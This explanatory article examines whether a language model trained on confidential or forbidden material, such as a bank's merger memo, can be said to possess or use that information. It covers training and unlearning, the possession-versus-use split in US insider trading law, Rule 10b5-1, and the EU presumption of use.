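# Can an AI model act on information it was trained on but forbidden to use?

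## How forbidden information gets into a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on enormous collections of documents. Some of these documents are restricted, such as a company's confidential plans, code under a licence with conditions, or personal data that someone has asked a firm to delete. Others are public but off limits for one purpose. For example, when a researcher tests a model's forecasts on past events, the model must not use outcomes that were in its training data. A model may be trained on forbidden material months before anyone asks it a question, and the question may contain none of that material. People disagree about whether the earlier training compromises the answer.

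Whether a model can act on information from its training is a question of both ability and permission. The model has the ability if training left the information in a form that affects what it writes. It has permission if its operator, the firm or person who runs it, is allowed to let it use the information. A model may be able to use a secret that its operator has a duty to keep out of the answer, and it may be unable to use a document that its operator is free to use, because training left no usable trace of it.

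### From documents to weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* explains the process with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. The first version is a guess that sales equal 2 times advertising plus 5,000. Training compares the model's predictions with the company's past figures and adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, arriving at, say, 50 times advertising plus 7,500.

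A language model has billions of weights, which are numbers that start out random. The training program takes a passage, such as one from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", and has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It then adjusts the weights to make each correct token slightly more likely next time, such as "people" after "There are few". It repeats this process with more text.

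The toy model also shows why deleting a document from storage does not change a trained model. Once training has set the formula's numbers to 50 and 7,500, the company can shred its sales ledgers, and the formula will still predict sales of 12,500 for an advertising budget of 100. The same is true of large models. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that deleting a data point from the training set leaves its information in the weights, and that someone who can only send the model queries can often still detect it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not a database from which an engineer can delete one entry. Nobody can cleanly locate a single training example in the weights, so the straightforward remedy is to train a new model without it, which is very expensive.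 The Copyright Office also holds that discarding the data after training does not affect the infringement analysis, according to a summary by the law firm Cline Williams, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Training usually happens more than once. After the first and largest round, anyone who has the weights can continue training on a smaller set of documents, which is called fine-tuning. Perplexity and Nvidia both built models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, so their models started with whatever Llama 3's training data had left in the weights.

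Forbidden material can enter at any of these stages, often without anyone deciding that it should. Much of the training text comes from bulk copies of the web. Common Crawl, which publishes such copies, told the U.S. Copyright Office that it supplied 82% of the raw tokens behind GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When developers clean the text, they sometimes remove the name of a work's author or owner, which leaves restricted text in the data without a sign of the restriction. Users' conversations are another source. OpenAI's help pages, as the Office quotes them, told users that ChatGPT improves by further training on their chats unless they opt out.

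Companies also hand over their own records. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives a software vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records and troubleshooting guides. The vendor removes the names and serial numbers before training. That helps with privacy, but the vendor's system can still learn which failures matter and which repairs work, and a competitor would pay for that knowledge. Brown's real example is Google's reported plan to buy the de-identified business data of Spirit Airlines, including years of internal communications.

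### Weights and context

The weights are separate from the context, which is the text the model can read while it produces an answer, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for use on later tokens. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this store "activation memory", in contrast to the "parametric memory" of the weights. Activation memory lasts only until the session ends, but it lets a model answer questions about a new document without any change to its weights.

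Every answer draws on both the model's weights and the context it is given. A clean input, meaning a prompt and supporting documents that contain none of the forbidden information, therefore controls only one of the two sources. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore the context when it conflicts with what they absorbed in training. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that in such conflicts, reliance on the weights rises steadily as the context grows longer. Both findings concern contradictions, but a secret usually adds to the public record rather than contradicting it, and a test built on contradictions cannot measure how much of that added information reaches the answer.

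*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) sorts the contents of an answer by origin, counting whatever the context entails as contextual knowledge and everything else as coming from the weights. This rule works for scoring a benchmark, but it is weak evidence of where a statement came from. The model may have reached a conclusion that follows from the supplied documents because of something in its weights, and a conclusion that doesn't follow could have come from any of millions of training documents. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about citations: placing evidence in the context does not show that the answer depends on it. The paper adds that knowledge loses its provenance once it is in the weights, so nobody can look up its source there.

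### What a prohibition forbids

A rule that makes information "forbidden" may bar a person from acquiring, holding, using or disclosing it, but few rules bar all four.

A duty of confidence can restrict how someone uses information they acquired lawfully. For example, a private company may show its accounts, under a non-disclosure agreement, to an investment firm that is considering lending it money. The firm may keep the accounts while it considers the loan, but may not disclose them or use them for any other purpose. Michael, Griswold and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that such an agreement may bar the firm from using the information for any financial benefit. US insider trading law is narrower in one respect, because it requires a purchase or sale of securities. An investor who learns a secret and merely keeps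 the shares they already own has generally not broken it. But Michael and colleagues add that brokers and investment advisers must maintain controls against misuse whether or not anyone trades.

A copyright licence may instead restrict how material is distributed. Under the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, anyone may download, keep, run and study the code, but anyone who distributes a program based on it must do so under the same licence. This restricts a form of disclosure, and it covers the code as written but not the ideas behind it. If code has no licence, copying it for training may itself infringe copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies.

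The right to erasure restricts the holding of personal data. If a woman closes her account with a dating service and successfully asks it to delete her profile, the service must stop storing, using or disclosing the profile, even if it collected the profile lawfully. In the European Union, this right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Where a firm has processed personal data unlawfully, the person concerned can request erasure or a regulator can order it without a request, as Velli (2024) explains, though erasing the data may be technically complex for an AI model. According to Bogen and colleagues, it is still debated whether Article 17 applies to trained models at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, does not treat model weights as automatically free of personal data, and in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024)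 it accepts that such data may remain "absorbed" in them.

A date limit in a forecasting test is the mildest of these rules. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model could have predicted the US presidential election of November 2024 from what people knew that October, but the model's training data runs into 2025. The election result is public, so anyone may acquire, keep and repeat it. The test forbids only using it in the forecast. If the model does use it, the only harm is that the test overstates the model's forecasting ability, an error known as look-ahead bias.

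A model that contains forbidden information could still comply with a ban on using it, as long as it doesn't draw on that information. But if the ban is on holding the information, and having it in the weights counts as holding it, the ban is already broken before the model answers, even if the model never uses the information.

### Four claims about a document and an answer

People who complain that a model "used" a document may mean any of the following:

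1. Membership: the document was in the training data.
2. Reproduction: the model can output the document's text, exactly or nearly so.
3. Influence: the document changed a given answer. The comparison is with the counterfactual model, the one that the same training would have produced without the document.
4. Derivation: the answer took its content from the document.

A document can be in a model's training data without the model being able to recall it or the document affecting a given answer. Suppose a firm trains a model on a million documents, one of which is a canteen menu. The model guesses wrong when asked what was for lunch that day, however the question is phrased. When asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", as it would have done without the menu.

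Training data can influence a model's behavior even if the model can't reproduce it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a model whose developer trained it on worked mathematical solutions without authorization and later has to remove their effect. The developer might block the model from answering the questions in that collection. But if the solutions taught the model a general skill, it may still solve other hard problems that it would otherwise have failed, even though nobody can extract the solutions from it.

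Influence and derivation are harder to distinguish, but an answer can show one without the other. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, an effect that fades quickly as training continues. It seems to follow that a soup recipe in the first batches could alter the wording of a later answer about company law, even though the answer was not derived from the recipe. Conversely, if two training documents contain the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model learned the fact only from those two documents.

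A model's output can resemble forbidden material even if the model wasn't trained on that material. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data and the model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman.

These questions came up in a dispute in September 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen who had been working on that system for four years, suspects that the discovery drew on his team's work, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the finding matched that research, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial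 intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic answered in The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre cites the match as evidence of derivation, while Anthropic denies membership, meaning that the conversations were in the training data. If Anthropic is right, the conversations were only context in the Copenhagen team's own sessions and could not have reached the discovery through the weights.

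### The bank's memo

In this invented example, a bank fine-tunes a language model on its internal memos so that staff can ask it about the bank's work. In one memo, a banker writes that company A will buy company B, a deal the banker is advising on. The plan is secret, and B's share price will probably jump when A announces it. That makes the memo material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is information not yet public that would matter to a reasonable investor. Some weeks later, a trader at the bank who has never heard of the deal gives the model only B's public filings and asks whether to buy B's shares. The model recommends buying, citing B's low debt and growing cash reserves, both of which appear in the filings.

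The memo was certainly in the model's training data, but little else is certain. The model may be unable to name B's buyer, since only that one memo mentioned the deal. Gao and colleagues cite findings that a model trained on "X is Y" does not automatically answer "Y is X", and that facts are reliably retrievable only if training presented them in varied forms. The memo could still have shifted the weights towards a more favourable view of B without leaving anything that a user could get the model to recite. Or it might have made no difference, because the filings were good enough that a model never trained on the memo would have made the same recommendation. We can't tell which happened from the reasons the model gives.

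The law is also unsettled. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, an article from another law firm, addresses nearly the same question, whether a firm in effect trades on inside information when its traders rely on a model trained on that information and no human reviewed the data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has not yet brought a case on that theory, and Michael and colleagues know of no reported case about insider trading by or through an AI model.

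If the trader buys the shares, has the bank traded on the basis of inside information, or only while possessing it? Does it matter that the trader didn't know about the memo, when other people at the bank chose the training data? Would the model have given the same advice without the memo, and could anyone find out? Could the bank have told the model to ignore the memo, or removed the memo's contents from the model after training? How could the bank prove to a regulator that the memo did not affect the advice?

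## Possession and use in insider trading law

In the United States, it is illegal to buy or sell a security "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. The phrase plainly covers a person who trades because of the information. Courts have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether it also covers a person who knew the information but would have made the same trade without it.

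Nelson (2025), in *Scienter Potentia Est*, gives the example of an employee who plans to sell her shares in her company at the end of the week to make the down payment on a home. She has no written trading plan. During the week she learns, before the news is public, that a competitor is about to buy the company, and on Friday she sells anyway. Under a possession standard she has broken the law, because she knowingly held inside information when she sold. Under a use standard she has not, because the information must have played a causal part in the trade, and she already planned to sell. The Supreme Court has never settled which standard applies, so the answer depends on where the case is brought. Each federal appeals court, or circuit, binds only the trial courts under it, and most circuits cover separate regions.

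No statute defines insider trading. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which outlaws any "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under it in 1942. An insider who sells on an exchange usually says nothing, but courts treat the silence as deceptive because a company's director owes a duty to its shareholders and must either disclose the secret or abstain from trading. The Supreme Court described the offence in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) as trading "on the basis of" inside information, but nobody disputed in that case that the trader had used it, so the Court did not need to say what the phrase required.

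Fraud also requires scienter, an intent to deceive. Verstein (2021) observes in *Mixed Motives Insider Trading* that judges who treat the dispute as one about scienter tend to require use, while judges who start from the words "in connection with" tend to accept possession as enough.

### Teicher: information in the human brain

Victor Teicher traded shares of takeover targets for a living. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the lawyer Michael David regularly told him which companies clients of David's firm were thinking of buying. On February 21, 1986, David called to say Dominion Textile was going to bid for Avondale Mills. Teicher ordered 20,000 Avondale shares that day but could get only 3,500. He bought more the following week and sold everything when Dominion announced its bid, making about $37,000.

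Teicher's co-defendant Ross Frankel, an analyst at an investment bank, claimed he had honest reasons for buying shares in the tobacco company American Brands. He said he had researched the company, thought lawsuits had pushed its share price too low, and heard a takeover rumor. According to evidence at trial, Frankel had rehearsed a list of such reasons with a colleague after the SEC began asking questions.

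The trial judge told the jury that it was enough that the defendants traded while knowingly possessing the inside information, and that the government did not have to prove they traded because of it. On appeal, Teicher and Frankel objected that under that instruction a jury could convict people who had traded on public information alone.

The Second Circuit gave several reasons for favoring the judge's instruction. The SEC had long read the law that way. The words "in connection with" suggest a loose link between the deception and the trade. A duty to disclose or abstain makes no exception for people with other reasons to trade. The court also thought the standard simple to apply because, unlike a loaded weapon that can be left unfired, "material information can not lay idle in the human brain." A trader who has already decided to buy and then receives a tip might buy more, or might go ahead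 when public news would otherwise have changed their mind. A court that considers only whether the tip caused the decision to buy would miss these effects.

The judges cited no evidence for this psychological claim. It concerns people who are aware of what they know, so it does not automatically apply to a model's weights.

The Second Circuit did not rule on the point either. It found that any mistake in the instruction was harmless, since no reasonable jury could believe that these traders knew their tips were secret, important and stolen but had not traded on them. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit therefore called the discussion "clearly dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and are not binding. It added that when the Second Circuit rejected the defendants' excuses, it had considered why they traded, as a use standard requires. The Second Circuit has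 nevertheless treated knowing possession as enough in later cases, and Nelson cites *United States v. Royer* (2008) for that rule.

### Adler: the strong inference

The facts of *Adler* were harder. Harvey Pegram had co-founded Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer, and in 1989 he sat on its board and owned 869,897 of its shares. On September 14 he attended a board meeting where, according to the SEC, the directors heard that the company's largest customer was about to sharply reduce or stop its orders. Pegram sold 20,000 shares between September 19 and September 26. Comptronix announced the loss of orders on October 6, and its share price fell from $3.63 to $2.63 over two trading days. The SEC calculated that Pegram had avoided $17,625 in losses.

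Pegram replied that he had planned the sale before the meeting so that he could buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. He had sought approval from the company's lawyer on August 4. His broker swore that on September 1 they had discussed selling 20,000 shares. The broker also swore that he had told Pegram that an agreement barring insiders from selling would expire on September 14, which turned out to be the day of the board meeting. Pegram sold only about 2.3% of his holding. The trial judge found this convincing enough to dismiss the claim without a trial.

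By November 1992 Pegram had left the company. On November 15 the board learned that senior managers might have made $4 million in false accounting entries. One director, Pegram's old friend Richard Adler, joined by telephone from Taiwan. At 7:53 the next morning Pegram called Adler and they spoke for 72 seconds. At 7:55 he called his wife, and at about 8:07 she ordered their broker to sell 50,000 shares. By November 24 the couple had sold 150,000. Comptronix disclosed the suspected fraud the following day, and the shares fell from $22 to just over $6. The SEC estimated that the couple avoided more than $2.3 million in losses.

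The Pegrams had also planned their sale earlier. That summer they had decided to sell 150,000 shares after their broker advised them to diversify, and in August a tax planner had recommended selling in the last quarter of the year. A death in the family delayed the sale, and Mrs. Pegram testified that November 16 was her first chance to call the broker. The couple still held about 250,000 shares when the price collapsed, and lost roughly $4 million. Pegram said that he had called Adler about prices for electronic parts and had called his wife to wake her up. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then ruled for the defendants.

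The Eleventh Circuit reversed both decisions. It held that the SEC must prove that the insider used the inside information, and that knowingly possessing it while trading is not enough. But possession creates a "strong inference" of use, which the insider can try to rebut with evidence that the information had no causal connection to the trade. The jury then weighs all the evidence. Because of the inference, the SEC does not need direct evidence of a motive that only the trader knows. The inference does not seem to shift the final burden of persuasion, since the court remarked that the SEC could write a rule to do that.

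For the 1989 sale, the judges accepted that Pegram had strong evidence of a plan, but still sent the question to a jury because the news might have hastened the sale or changed the price he was willing to accept. So it is not enough for a defendant to show that he would have sold at some point. His actual sale must be compared with the one he would have made without the information, including its timing and price.

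Pegram denied knowing about the fraud at all, so finding that he had used inside information in the 1992 sale required two inferences. A jury could infer from the phone calls that Adler had told him about the fraud, and then infer from his possession of that information that he had used it. Pegram's plan could explain some of this evidence, but it did not explain an order placed that same evening by Philip Choy, a business associate. Pegram called Choy at 8:02, and at 9:39 Choy faxed an order to sell 5,000 Comptronix shares.

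### Smith: use in a criminal case

Later the same year, in *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit also required use, but it would not infer use from possession. Richard Smith, an executive at PDA Engineering, had told a colleague by voicemail that he had sold all his stock and was going to sell more short (sell shares he did not own, hoping to buy them back for less) because he knew the price would drop when the company released its earnings. The price later fell by about 38%. Smith avoided losses of around $150,000 and made about $50,000 on the short sales.

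Smith's jury had heard instructions much more favorable to the defense than those in Teicher's case. The government had to prove that Smith traded because of the inside information, but the information only had to be "a significant factor" in his decision, not his sole reason. Smith argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove it was *the* reason. The government argued that it should not have had to prove any causal link.

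The Ninth Circuit sided with the trial judge. It reasoned that someone who makes a plan, learns a secret and carries out the plan unchanged has no intent to deceive. A possession standard, it said, would go a long way toward making insider trading, which then carried up to ten years in prison, a crime that requires no guilty mind. The court also declined to adopt the Eleventh Circuit's inference from *Adler*, a civil case, because the Constitution does not allow a presumption in a criminal trial that would shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant. It left open whether such a presumption is proper in civil cases. The judges thought prosecutors would manage without the presumption, because circumstances often show that a defendant used the information. They gave the example of someone who has never invested before, learns a secret, and the next day puts a large sum into options that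 pay off only if the share price soars.

*United States v. Smith* also involved another kind of taint. Somebody had illegally retrieved and recorded the voicemail, and the SEC opened its investigation after hearing about the recording. Smith argued that the court should exclude all the evidence the SEC then found, because it would never have investigated without the recording. The court refused, holding that a lead is not enough to taint an entire investigation. The SEC had spent eight months gathering trading records and interviewing witnesses itself. To taint a particular piece of evidence, the illegal information must have significantly directed investigators toward it, and an unbroken causal chain is not sufficient. A court can therefore accept that information made a difference to a result and still hold the result untainted.

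The Supreme Court declined to review *Teicher* in 1993 and *Smith* in 1999, according to a list of cases in a Justice Department brief.

### Rule 10b5-1

In 2000 the SEC wrote its own rule, Rule 10b5-1, as the Eleventh Circuit had suggested it could. Under the current text, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the trader "was aware of" that information at the time. The SEC does not have to show that the information affected the trade.

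A trader can escape liability by proving that the trade followed an earlier plan. Before becoming aware of the secret, the person must have entered into a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written plan. The arrangement must specify the amount, price and date, include a written formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them, or leave the person no further influence over the trades. Suppose a director adopts a program in January that will sell 1,000 shares on the first trading day of each month from June, provided the price is above $50. If she learns in July that profits have collapsed, the program can keep selling. But if she then changes the amount, price or timing, the rule treats her as ending the old plan and adopting a new one while aware of the secret.

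Plans must also be in good faith, and amendments in 2022 added waiting periods. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading, and sometimes 120, depending on when the company reports its results. Most other people must wait 30 days. These conditions would have defeated Pegram's defense of the 1989 sale, because he was a director and sold less than three weeks after the conversation with his broker. Nelson's employee would fail too, since she wrote nothing down.

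An organization has a separate defense if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and the organization had reasonable policies to prevent its decision-makers from trading illegally. Such policies might ban trading in any company whose secrets the organization holds, or keep those secrets from its traders. This lets a bank advise on a takeover in one department and trade the target's shares in another. The trader in the bank memo example had never heard of the deal, so the bank would probably try this defense first, though the rule does not mention a model trained on the memo.

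The rule did not end the split. Verstein lists decisions on every side since 2000. The Eleventh Circuit applied *Adler* again in 2004 and the Seventh Circuit did so in 2013, while the Eighth Circuit followed *Smith* in a criminal case in 2008. Some judges have justified such decisions by citing the rule's statement that it "does not modify the scope of insider trading law in any other respect." A federal trial court in Georgia cited those words when it applied *Adler* in 2018. On that reading, awareness is necessary but not sufficient for liability. The reading is strained because "in any other respect" implies that the rule does change the law on awareness.

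A more serious objection is that the SEC had no power to make the change. Section 10(b) lets the SEC forbid deception, and the Supreme Court has insisted that only fraud can violate the section. If a person who carries out an old plan deceives nobody, the SEC cannot make that person liable by writing a rule under section 10(b). The SEC does have a possession rule for tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares from its shareholders. But it wrote that rule under a different section, and the Supreme Court held in *O'Hagan* that this section lets the SEC prevent fraud by forbidding some acts that are not themselves fraudulent. However, the Eleventh Circuit itself wrote that the SEC could adopt a possession standard by rule if the strong inference proved inadequate.

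Some courts deferred to the SEC. One in Illinois did so in 2014 under the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The SEC can still point out that section 10(b) expressly authorizes it to write rules, but judges must now decide for themselves whether this rule fits the statute.

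### Which standard is better?

Supporters of the possession standard worry most about proof, because only the trader knows his or her motives and can invent better ones afterwards, as Frankel seems to have done. The strong inference in *Adler* partly addresses this worry in civil cases. In criminal cases, Verstein cites reports that many prosecutors decline to ask for a possession instruction even where the court would allow it, which suggests that they do not find the use standard a great burden. This is decent evidence, but it comes from the cases that prosecutors chose to bring. In 1983 the SEC's general counsel acknowledged that the agency would be "cautious" about suing a trader who had a plausible alternative explanation, so the cases in which proof is hardest may never reach a court.

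Courts also disagree about fairness. The Second Circuit thought that anyone who knows a secret has an advantage over other traders, but the court in *United States v. Smith* reasoned that an insider who ignores the secret has no such advantage.

The Ninth Circuit's use standard does not cover insiders who profit by deciding not to trade. Jesse Fried, a law professor whose argument Verstein recounts, points out that an insider can go ahead with a planned trade when secret information supports it and cancel when it does not. Suppose an executive plans to sell a share for $100, and secret news is equally likely to send it to $80 or $120. Without the news, she always gets $100. With it, she sells for $100 when the news is bad and keeps a share worth $120 when the news is good, for an average of $110. Her sales don't violate a use standard, because she would have made them all without the news,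 and US law does not punish her for the sales she cancels.

A possession standard also has drawbacks. Verstein mentions Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who has often served on the boards of companies he invests in. What he learns at one company could make it illegal for him to trade the shares of another, so a strict rule might discourage him from joining boards. Executives might also avoid information they need for their work. Nobody has measured whether these drawbacks are larger than the ones Fried identifies.

 

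The Ninth Circuit reasons that section 10(b) prohibits fraud, and that a person who would have traded anyway does not intend to defraud anyone. Donna Nagy, another law professor whom Verstein discusses, replies that a director who trades with shareholders must disclose every important fact they would want to know. On this view, the test is whether the shareholders would have acted differently if they had known the secret, regardless of the director's reasons for trading. This is a good reply for directors who trade their own company's shares, but not for an executive who trades a competitor's shares, because that executive has no such duty to the competitor's shareholders.

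### Two other tests

Verstein proposes a primary-motive test, under which a trader is liable if and only if the main reason for the trade was unlawful. An executive who urgently needs cash could sell a few shares even after just seeing slightly disappointing earnings, but an investor with a vague wish to rebalance a portfolio could not buy after a corrupt tip about a takeover. Courts already compare motives this way in tax, bankruptcy and jury selection cases.

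The primary-motive test rests on the principle that two traders who differ only in their knowledge of inside information should expect to earn the same. Verstein models the trades that each standard permits, using numerical examples. People who trade for personal reasons, such as needing cash, have an expected profit of $0 if they never learn inside information. If they do learn it, they expect to make $20 under a use standard, lose $10 under a possession standard, and make $0 under the primary-motive test. The test does less well for people who trade on honest research. They would earn $60 without inside information, but with it they would earn $68 under a use standard and only $38 under the primary-motive test. Verstein still prefers the primary-motive test, partly because the exact figures depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

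The $10 loss under the possession standard also depends on the model permitting trades that go against the secret, such as selling despite good news. The entire loss comes from these trades, and Rule 10b5-1 has no exception for them. If the model barred them too, the figure for people with personal reasons would be $0, the same as under Verstein's own test.

European Union law presumes that an insider who has inside information and trades in the securities it concerns has used that information. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), after the Belgian regulator fined a company and one of its managers for buying the company's own shares for an employee scheme shortly before the company published news that raised the price. The regulator need not prove intent. The Court assumed that such information enters into the decision to trade, which resembles the Second Circuit's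 remark about the brain. But the insider must have a chance to rebut the presumption, and the test is whether the trade took unfair advantage of the information, which the law was meant to prevent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 keeps the presumption. It also protects firms that effectively keep the information away from the people who decide on trades, and people meeting an obligation they took on before they learned the information.

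### One trader with a tip and honest research

Suppose an analyst spends six months studying a company and decides to buy 10,000 shares on Monday. She keeps dated notes but has no contract or written trading plan. On Sunday a lawyer sells her the information that a client is about to bid for the company. She knows the lawyer is breaking a duty. On Monday she buys either the 10,000 shares she had planned or twice as many.

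| Standard | She buys 10,000 shares | She buys 20,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Possession (Rule 10b5-1) | Liable | Liable |
| Strong inference (*Adler*) | A jury decides whether her notes rebut the inference | Probably liable, as the notes explain only half the order |
| Use (*Smith*) | Liable only if the government proves that the tip was a significant factor | Probably liable |
| Primary motive (Verstein) | Not liable if the research was her stronger reason | Depends on whether the court weighs the order as a whole |
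| Presumed use (*Spector*) | Liable unless she rebuts the presumption | Probably liable |

The smaller purchase is difficult because either reason would have been enough on its own. She would have bought the shares without the tip, so the tip seems not to have caused the purchase. But she would also have bought them without the research, because of the tip, so by the same reasoning the research did not cause it either. Verstein reads *Smith* to mean that she would be acquitted, since the tip did not change what she did. The instruction the Ninth Circuit approved does not clearly lead to acquittal, because a jury could find that the tip was a significant factor in her decision even though she would have bought the shares without it.

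If the lawyer had instead told her that the company was about to fail, and she had dropped her plan to buy, she would not be liable under any of these standards, because she would not have traded. But if she had already placed an order, cancelling it because of the inside information would be insider dealing under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation.

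## Whether a trained model counts as possessing or using inside information

Courts developed the possession and use standards for people who know a secret when they trade. In the bank memo example, the trader has never heard of the deal, and the only link between the purchase and the secret is a model whose training data included the memo. Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case on this question in July 2026, and Manabat, in *Artificial Insider*, found no statute or SEC rule written for it. A court would therefore have to apply the ordinary elements of the offense: a purchase or sale, on the basis of MNPI, in breach of a duty, with scienter.

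### The memo, element by element

Suppose the trader buys 10,000 shares of B for the bank's own account. The bank has then made a purchase. The model cannot be the buyer because it is not a legal person. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, reach the same conclusion for European law and attribute a model's trades to whoever uses it. The memo is also material and nonpublic, at least until A announces the deal.

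The bank owes its duty to company A, which told the bank about its plans in confidence. The defendant in *O'Hagan* was a partner at a law firm who traded on a client's planned takeover bid, although he had not worked on the deal. The Supreme Court held that breaching a duty to the source of the information is enough for liability, even if the trader owes nothing to the company whose shares he buys. The bank's duty to A is similar, so it doesn't matter that the bank owes none to B's shareholders.

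The other two elements depend on what somebody knew. The banker who wrote the memo knows about the deal but did not trade, and may not know that the model exists. The trader who bought the shares does not know about the deal. An engineer copied a folder of memos into the training data, perhaps without opening it, and a compliance officer approved the model.

### Whose awareness counts?

Michael and colleagues focus on the people who built and ran the system. On their account, the SEC could examine how staff reviewed the data, whether anyone knew that it included secrets, who set the model's permissions and whether a person checked its answers, without having to show that the model "knew" anything. Courts do not automatically attribute everything employees know to their firm, but they may sometimes attribute what employees know through their work, especially if those employees load data, develop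 models, approve them, trade or monitor trading.

On this approach, much depends on what the engineer knew. If she knew that the folder held memos about live deals and that traders would use the model, the SEC could argue that the bank was aware of the deal when it bought the shares. It could make much the same argument if she suspected this and deliberately avoided checking. But if she ran a filter to remove deal memos and it missed one, she was at most careless, which does not amount to an intent to deceive.

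Even if the bank was aware of the memo through its engineer, the memo may have had no effect on the recommendation. Under Rule 10b5-1, that would not be a defense. In a court that follows *United States v. Smith*, however, prosecutors would have to prove that the memo was a significant factor in the purchase. The strong inference from *Adler* is also less convincing here than it was for Pegram. It's reasonable to suspect that a director who sells after hearing bad news has acted on it, but one document among a million in a training set may have made no difference to the recommendation.

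The Gesmer article, by Braeden Anderson, raises a more ambitious theory, which it calls untested, that training a model on inside information could itself be a misuse of the information, even if no human ever saw it. In another piece, *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models* (2026), Anderson describes the problem of secrets inside a model as "still largely untouched by doctrine." The theory would make cases much easier to prove, because the SEC could rely on the training records without showing that any answer depended on the memo. But it is hard to reconcile with section 10(b), which covers deception in connection with a purchase or sale. In *O'Hagan* the Supreme Court said the fraud is complete when someone uses the information to trade, not when they acquire it. If the bank trains the model and never trades, it may have broken its confidentiality agreement with A,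 but it has not committed insider trading.

The bank's lawyers would prefer to focus on the trader, who was not aware of the memo in any ordinary sense. That is a good defense for the trader personally, but a weaker one for the bank, because the bank is the buyer and its own banker knew all about the deal.

Poelzig and Dittrich read the law even less favorably to the firm. The main ban in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies to anyone who "possesses" inside information, while a later paragraph of the same article refers to people who know or ought to know that they have it. They infer from the difference in wording that possession does not require any human to know the information. In their view, a person or firm possesses inside information if the model they use takes it in and trades on it, but not if the model merely could have looked it up. They mainly discuss secrets that a user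 enters or that a model finds by searching. Their analysis fits a memo from the training data less well, because the fact that the model took in the memo during training does not establish that the memo played any part in the decision to buy B.

### "The individual making the investment decision"

The defense for firms in Rule 10b5-1 could cover the bank, but it is worded for a human decision-maker. The firm must have had reasonable policies, and "the individual making the investment decision" must have been unaware of the inside information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

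If the trader reads the recommendation, checks B's filings and then decides to buy, the trader is clearly the individual who made the decision, and the bank meets the first condition. If the trader approves two hundred recommendations a day without reading the reasons, it is less clear who decided. If the model places the orders itself, there may be no such individual. A court could then treat whoever deployed the model as the decision-maker, and what the engineer knew would matter again. Or the court could deny the defense, since the firm has to prove it and cannot name an individual who was unaware. A court seems least likely to treat the model as the individual, because the word ordinarily means a human being and nobody has explained how a court would test a model's awareness.

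The policy condition is a bigger problem for the bank, even if the trader made the decision. If a bank keeps a document away from its traders and then lets them consult a model trained on it, a court would have good reason to find its policies unreasonable. The bank could say its policy worked, since its traders could not open the memo and never learned what was in it. But when the SEC adopted the rule in 2000, it explained that the defenses were for trades where the information clearly "was not a factor in the decision," and that isn't clear here.

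Poelzig and Dittrich want to adapt the equivalent European defense. They think firms could hardly ever rebut the EU's presumption of use for a model, because nobody can retrace how a complex model reached its decision. They propose a "compliance by design" defense, under which a firm that took reasonable technical steps to keep inside information out of its model's inputs would not be liable if some got in anyway. They would give individuals the same defense, since an employee who runs a trading model cannot explain its decisions either.

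Under the proposal, a court would examine the firm's precautions instead of the model's reasoning. Precautions leave records, so this would make cases much easier to decide. But a firm with good precautions could keep the profits from a trade that depended on a secret. The bank in the example would not benefit, because it put the memo into the training data.

### Virtu and the duty to keep controls

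Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act and section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act also require brokers and investment advisers to maintain controls against misuse of inside information, and the SEC can enforce this duty even if no trade occurs.

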